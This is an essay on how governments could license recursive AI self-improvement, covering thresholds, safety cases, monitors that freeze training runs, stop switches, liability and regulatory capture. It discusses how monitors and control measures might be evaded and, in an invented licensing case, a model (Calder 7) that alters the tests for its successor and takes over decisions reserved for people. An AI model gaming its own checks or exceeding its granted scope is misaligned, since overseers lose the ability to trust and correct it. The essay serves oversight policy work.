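Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Many copies of a model might work together to improve that model, the software around it or a different model. A law would have to specify which of these counted as self-improvement. Salvaggio also doubts that a closed loop would make much progress, comparing it to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. Copies with the same training tend to converge on the same ideas, so they need feedback from outside the loop to identify their errors.

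This objection makes a single dramatic start to RSI harder to believe in, but it suggests where to look for smaller ones. Salvaggio cites a technical paper that describes each such loop as a bet that an automatic signal can replace a person's judgement. A company makes that substitution for one kind of decision at a time, and each substitution has a date. For example, an automated score might replace the researcher who used to choose between two experiments.

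### Three possible thresholds

| Threshold | Who could measure it | How a company could stay just below it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research done without people | Evaluators with access to internal records | Add token human instructions |
| Measured acceleration | Evaluators with scores for unreleased models | Choose a favourable baseline or test |
| A successor trained without human approval | Auditors with records of training runs | Have someone approve without really checking |

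The share of research done without humans is the measure closest to what most people mean by RSI, but it is easy to manipulate. Under Google DeepMind's rule, an engineer could stop a code change from counting as "fully autonomous" by typing a third message. Evaluators could look for real human decisions instead, but they would have to judge thousands of cases themselves or have an AI judge them, as Anthropic did.

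Anthropic already uses a threshold based on acceleration. According to Cotra, the threshold in its safety framework is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed this threshold. In its stock market filing, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Whether AI has doubled the pace of research can depend on rounding, as Anthropic's August risk report shows. The company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic's estimate may have been honest, since it thought its figure more likely too high than too low. But a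 company that wanted to avoid new duties could make the same claim, and the public would have had no way to tell the difference. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A successor trained without human approval is the easiest threshold to check. Training a frontier model takes months and a lot of computing power, so the company has to plan it, and an auditor can ask who approved it. But a person can approve a plan without understanding it, and a company could call a new model an update to the old one. AI could also do all the research behind the next model while a manager still approved the final run, so this threshold could come too late to slow the research.

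### One permission or many

A single permission suits an event with a clear before and after, such as switching on the Zwentendorf reactor. RSI doesn't have such a clear starting point. In February 2026, AI led less than 1% of the research at Anthropic. By August it led 26%, so someone who approved the project in February would have approved a very different one. A vote held in August might have gone out of date just as quickly.

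A country could still decide in advance whether any company may let AI choose the research and train its successor without people, since Anthropic measured no fully autonomous research in August. Companies may well know beforehand that they are approaching this step. In a video for investors in November, Anthropic predicted that Claude would find ways to train models with less computing power "entirely by itself", according to a transcript published by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. But a ban on this last step would not affect the earlier ones, which may bring most of the acceleration.

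Training each new model has a planned date and a person who can be held responsible for it, so permission can be required each time. In the research between models, staff hand over more decisions to AI every week, so that work needs a continuing licence rather than repeated permissions. Under the licence, inspectors can see which decisions AI has taken over and stop the work if it has gone beyond what the public allowed. A continuing licence with a new permission before each successor is therefore more suitable than one permission at the start. If companies began updating their models continuously, there would be no separate successors to approve, and the public would have to rely on the licence alone.

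## What permission for a self-improving project would require

No country has an authority that could license AI-led research or approve each successor model, and people are still working out what the rules should be. In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, the American nonprofit where Jackson works, began a project, funded by an $875,000 grant, to design them (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Other groups have proposed parts of a system, and OpenAI has applied some of them to itself.

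### Three proposals from outside the companies

In work for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, James Ginns, Lydia Preston and Malcolm Murray have designed a structure for governing recursive self-improvement (RSI). They do not expect a verified moratorium, so they assume RSI will happen and ask how people could keep control of it.

AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which several civil society groups published on September 24 during the UN General Assembly, asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) "until it can be done safely". It points out that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and it calls for one common threshold that independent bodies verify. Four days later, Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, made a similar demand in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), which asks countries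 to press companies to limit RSI immediately, until researchers have worked out how to make it safe.

| | Ginns and colleagues | AI Safety Connect | Brakel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees the developer | An external panel that reports to a government body | An independent authority with power to enforce rules | Independent, binding oversight, with no body named |
| Who can halt the work | Automated monitors, immediately | Governments, through shutdown mechanisms | Not specified |
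| Who can restart it | Only a person on the external panel | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who approves a successor | A person, every time | Not specified | Not specified |

The two calls for a limit are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute signed the AI Safety Connect statement, and both texts cite Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. According to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026), Türk had asked for independent verification in place of self-reporting, and the industry has resisted such verification more consistently than anything else.

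Ginns and colleagues describe how to run a self-improving project, while AI Safety Connect and Brakel set out the conditions to meet before one starts. A government could adopt both kinds of proposal, but it would first have to decide how safe is safe enough, which neither AI Safety Connect nor Brakel specifies.

### Who applies and who decides

The company that controls the computing power would apply for permission, and it should have to name one senior person who is accountable for the project. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. An engineer who approves hundreds of AI decisions a day may not be checking any of them.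 A director who could lose their job over the result has a reason to make sure those decisions are checked.

At present the company also makes the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of its senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. AI Safety Connect would instead require developers to satisfy an independent authority, even for models they use only in-house.

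An expert authority can judge whether an application meets a standard, but it has no special right to decide how much danger everyone else should accept. That decision belongs with the legislature, which could draw on a citizens' assembly or a referendum before setting the standard in law. The authority would then have to refuse any project that the law forbade, and could refuse others as well.

The law would also have to say what happens if the authority misses its deadline. If the company could then go ahead, it would gain from submitting more paperwork than officials could review in time. A missed deadline should therefore count as a refusal, and the company should have the right to ask a court to order a decision.

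### What evidence the developer owes

The main document would be a safety case, which argues in writing, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as "this model cannot interfere with the training of its successor", and divides it into smaller claims that people can test. These might be that the model has no access to the training computers, that a monitor would notice if it tried to get access, and that staff could stop it in time.

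Suppose each of those three safeguards has a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. But if there is a 5% chance of some shared flaw that defeats all three, the total is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%

which is about 50 times as high. A model clever enough to get past one safeguard may well know how to get past the others, so reviewers should spend much of their time on what the safeguards have in common.

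In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be hard. An authority that demanded that level of rigour today might have to refuse every developer, which people who want a limit on RSI until it is safe would consider the right result.

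Tests can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks that failed in new ways once staff began to use it. The company's tests before deployment had not caught these failures, and it paused access. A first permission should therefore cover only a small, supervised trial.

AI Safety Connect wants auditors to choose what they test and to publish what they find without the company's approval. METR had much less freedom at Anthropic, which redacted the evidence METR found most informative. Auditors who publish everything could give away trade secrets or help a thief, so some findings have to stay private. The authority should decide which ones and give its reasons, so that the company can't hide a bad result by calling it commercially sensitive. The authority should also assign the auditors, because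 a company could choose lenient ones.

The evidence has to cover models that the public never sees, because a model that designs its successor would be an in-house model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for Californian and European law, covers models the company has released. It applies to in-house models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

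### Who can stop the work and who can restart it

Permission for recursive self-improvement must include both oversight and control. Manheim and Homewood (2025) say in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that policy documents often confuse the two. Control is operational and happens before or while a system runs. A panel that reads a report three months later has oversight, but by then it can't stop anything the report describes.

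Ginns and colleagues propose a structure in which any of several automated monitors could freeze a run on its own, and nobody inside the company could lift the freeze. In a thought experiment, they applied this structure to five hypothetical incidents and concluded that it would have stopped three before they took effect. Each incident resembled something AI systems have done in real tests.

A project that is easy to stop will sometimes be stopped by mistake. If any of three monitors could freeze the work, and each did so wrongly on 1% of days, the project would stop by mistake on about 3% of days, or 11 times a year. If the panel took two days to lift each freeze, the company would lose about three weeks of work a year. That delay seems acceptable for a project that might endanger everyone, but the company would complain constantly, and a tired panel might start lifting freezes without investigating.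 Panel members would need to be on call and to record why they lifted each freeze.

### What OpenAI has done by itself

OpenAI has stopped parts of its own work several times. Right after the Hugging Face break-in, it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When the company announced this on August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that the company moved resources towards safety.

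Since the eleven-day pause that began on September 20, OpenAI has cut frontier training off from the live internet, set its strongest models to test the containment continually, and introduced safety cases, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A central system can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Deciding to give the order takes much longer. Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious kind of alert, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. If those times still apply, a model could keep working for about an hour before anyone used the 35-second switch.

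OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and it says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that cared only about speed would be unlikely to have adopted these measures voluntarily, although the break-in had given OpenAI strong reasons to be seen taking action.

But no outsider could have made OpenAI wait another month or fined it for resuming too early. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also allows the company to adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would disclose the adjustment. Even so, the safeguards could weaken when the race was most dangerous.

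OpenAI partly agrees. Lehane (2026) concedes in the company's policy essay, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, that frontier labs "largely set their own rules", and asks Congress for mandatory ones. He also writes that fully autonomous RSI should not happen "unless and until it can be done safely", which is almost what AI Safety Connect demands. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks governments to help set the pace of development, but leaves concrete proposals for later.

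### Approving each successor

On November 30 Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested something close to a series of permissions. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards required before each step up. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* defines these limits relative to people. That gives the steps a purpose the public can understand, but under an agreement between labs, the labs would still decide when to take the next one.

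Ginns and colleagues' structure requires a person to approve the creation of every successor and any later promotion of it. That approval means little if the person's bonus depends on the new model. An outside reviewer who has approved nine successors without an accident may barely read the tenth application. Airports deal with this problem by showing baggage screeners fake images of weapons to see whether they notice. An authority could likewise submit a deliberately faulty safety case now and then, and replace reviewers who approve it.

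Because the risks of separate models add up, a legislature could set a limit for the whole project. If it allowed a 1% chance of catastrophe over ten successors, each could use up at most

1 − 0.99^(1/10) ≈ 0.1%

Nobody can currently measure a 0.1% risk from a new kind of AI. A risk budget would still make the authority explain how much risk it thought each approval had used. A company that reached the limit by its fourth model could not request approval for a fifth.

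### Accidents and liability

AI Safety Connect wants companies to report and investigate serious incidents quickly, thoroughly and in public. Lehane's narrower but more exact proposal would require a developer to notify another organisation promptly in writing if a model under development broke through that organisation's security and got into protected systems or confidential information. Under such a rule, Hugging Face would have learned sooner whose AI had attacked it.

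AI Safety Connect also asks governments to clarify who is liable for harm. Brakel insists that they must not give the companies a "liability shield". The United States did something similar for nuclear power in 1957, when it capped what reactor operators must pay after an accident because private companies would not otherwise build reactors. AI companies could ask for the same protection in return for accepting a licence. A safer rule is that a company that harms someone has to pay even if the authority approved the work.

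Liability gives a company a reason to be careful only up to the amount it can pay. A firm worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of damage goes bankrupt, and nine-tenths of the loss falls on other people. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized accidents, and an insurer might notice problems that officials had missed. For the worst accidents, the public has to rely on refusing permission beforehand.

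### Limits on what the owners may do

A project could pass every safety test and still leave its owners with enormous power. An AI that did whatever its owners asked could help them rig markets, break into rivals' computers or, as Katzke and Futerman fear, carry out a coup. Lehane writes that public rules should reduce the concentration of power. AI Safety Connect's list of dangers includes large-scale manipulation and human rights violations, but its three specific demands are mostly about safety and don't cover who may command the finished system.

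Permission to build a model could be separate from permission to use it. The owners might have to get approval for each new in-house use, keep a record of their instructions to the model that outsiders can inspect, and make sure that no one can give it orders alone. The same rules would have to apply to the government, which has more to gain than any company from a coup-proof army or a perfect surveillance system.

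Such rules are hard to enforce against people who already control a very capable AI, because they could use it to hide what they were doing. Enforcement would be easier if it started with the project, while inspectors could still understand the records.

### When permission ends

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission initially licenses a reactor for up to 40 years, a limit based on economic and antitrust considerations rather than the technology. For RSI, the pace of change in AI is a reason to choose a much shorter term. In six months, AI went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading about a quarter of it, so a licence might last only that long. It should lapse earlier if the AI takes over decisions that the application reserved for people, if an important claim in the safety case turns out to be false, or if someone else gains control of the company.

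When a licence expires, the company has to make its case again to continue. Under an open-ended licence, worried officials would have to gather evidence and overcome opposition to stop the project. Expiry also lets the public's representatives change the standard before each renewal. The drawback is that people who depend on the company's work, including patients waiting for a treatment, face uncertainty every six months about whether it will continue.

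### An invented application

Suppose a country's parliament, after a citizens' assembly and a referendum, has allowed AI to lead research under licence. Training a successor model needs separate approval. A company called Calder wants its model, Calder 7, to lead the research behind Calder 8.

| Date | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| January 3, 2028 | Calder's head of research | Applies for a licence and takes personal responsibility for the project |
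| January 10 | The licensing authority | Publishes the application, assigns two auditors and invites comments |
| March 6 | The auditors | Report that Calder 7 altered the tests for its successor in 3 of 40 trials |
| March 20 | The authority's five-member panel | Refuses the licence by four votes to one |
| April 3 | Calder | Appeals |
| May 15 | An independent tribunal | Tells the panel to reconsider; the refusal stands in the meantime |
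| June 12 | Calder | Submits a new safety case |
| July 10 | The panel | Grants a six-month licence for research only |
| September 2 | An automated monitor | Freezes the research; a panel member lifts the freeze 31 hours later |
| November 20 | The panel | Allows Calder to train Calder 8 but not to use it for research |
| January 10, 2029 | Nobody | The licence expires |

The panel refused because the safety case had claimed that Calder 7 could not influence those tests. The dissenting member would have let the research begin with people checking every result, and the authority published that opinion with the decision.

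Calder appealed on the grounds that an ambiguous instruction had caused two of the three alterations and that a foreign rival would overtake it during the delay. The tribunal agreed that the panel had ignored evidence about the instruction. It rejected the argument about the rival because parliament had already considered foreign competition when it passed the law. The tribunal couldn't grant the licence itself, since judges are no better than the panel at assessing AI.

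For the second attempt, Calder moved the tests to computers that Calder 7 couldn't reach. The auditors ran 200 new trials and found no alterations. This was encouraging but didn't prove that the alterations had stopped. If Calder 7 still altered tests 1.5% of the time, there would be about a 5% chance (0.985²⁰⁰) of seeing none in 200 trials. The panel therefore allowed the research but postponed the decision about training.

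The September freeze was a false alarm, as Calder's engineers had said from the start. It happened on a Saturday, and the company lost more than a day because its own staff were not allowed to restart the work.

By January, Calder 7 had begun to choose research topics, a task the application had reserved for people. The panel couldn't renew the licence on the old terms, so Calder had to apply again. Calder had waited 189 days for its first licence and held it for 184.

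### Expertise, speed and capture

Calder's critics might reasonably ask where the authority found its staff. AI companies pay far more than governments do, and Ginns and colleagues point out that regulators in nuclear power, aviation and finance have always assumed that people can understand the work. Money solves part of this. If a developer spent $5 billion on a model and paid a 1% fee, the authority would receive $50 million, five times the annual budget that Kornbluh gives for the federal testing centre. Putting the burden of proof on the developer also helps, because an official can refuse a safety case without finding its flaw if nobody outside the company can follow it. But if even the developer's own staff no longer understand the research, hiring more officials won't help, and the authority would have to refuse permission.

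Making a project wait for its review puts it at a greater disadvantage as AI speeds up the work. If a company needs G months to produce a successor and the review takes R months, a rival without reviews moves (G + R)/G times as fast. With six months of work and a two-month review, the rival is about 1.3 times as fast. If AI cuts the work to one month, the rival is three times as fast, and the company will press for a shorter review. Letting routine work continue without review, as Ginns and colleagues propose, reduces the gap. Beyond some point, though, the scheme works only if rivals abroad face similar rules or are too far behind to take advantage.

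Regulators may also come to see things as the industry does. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. AI companies have even more of the knowledge that officials need. Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), a statement from an American digital rights group, warns that the industry can't regulate itself and asks for strict regulation. That seems right, since the public can replace a captured regulator but not a company's own safety committee. Parliament could make capture harder by banning panel members from working for a developer for some years after they leave. It could also let outsiders appeal against an approval, because if only companies can appeal, a panel that wants to avoid trouble will learn to approve their projects.

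### Secrecy and central power

The public needs information to consent, but some information about a self-improving AI would be dangerous to publish. For example, an account of how one model escaped its containment could help another escape, because models learn from public text. The authority could publish the estimated risk, the conditions and any dissent, and show the rest to a committee of legislators. Voters would then be trusting people they can remove, which is how they already consent to most military secrets. This arrangement wouldn't be enough if the withheld information would change a reasonable person's answer. If the authority couldn't reveal that information, it would have to refuse the application, because it would otherwise be relying on the consent of people it had misled.

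Central control is also dangerous because the officials who grant licences can choose who gets the most powerful technology in the world, and they might favour a friend of the president. OpenAI argues that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power, and a single licensed project would have no competitors. But licensing five projects to keep any one owner from dominating would create five chances of losing control of the AI.

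Dividing the authority's powers would reduce the danger. The panel could stop a project but not direct it, courts could overturn the panel's decisions, and the government would need a separate law to use a licensed model itself. These protections would work against an ordinary corrupt official but might not hold against a government that had already used such a model to gain control of the courts. The limits on use would therefore have to come into force before the first licence was issued.
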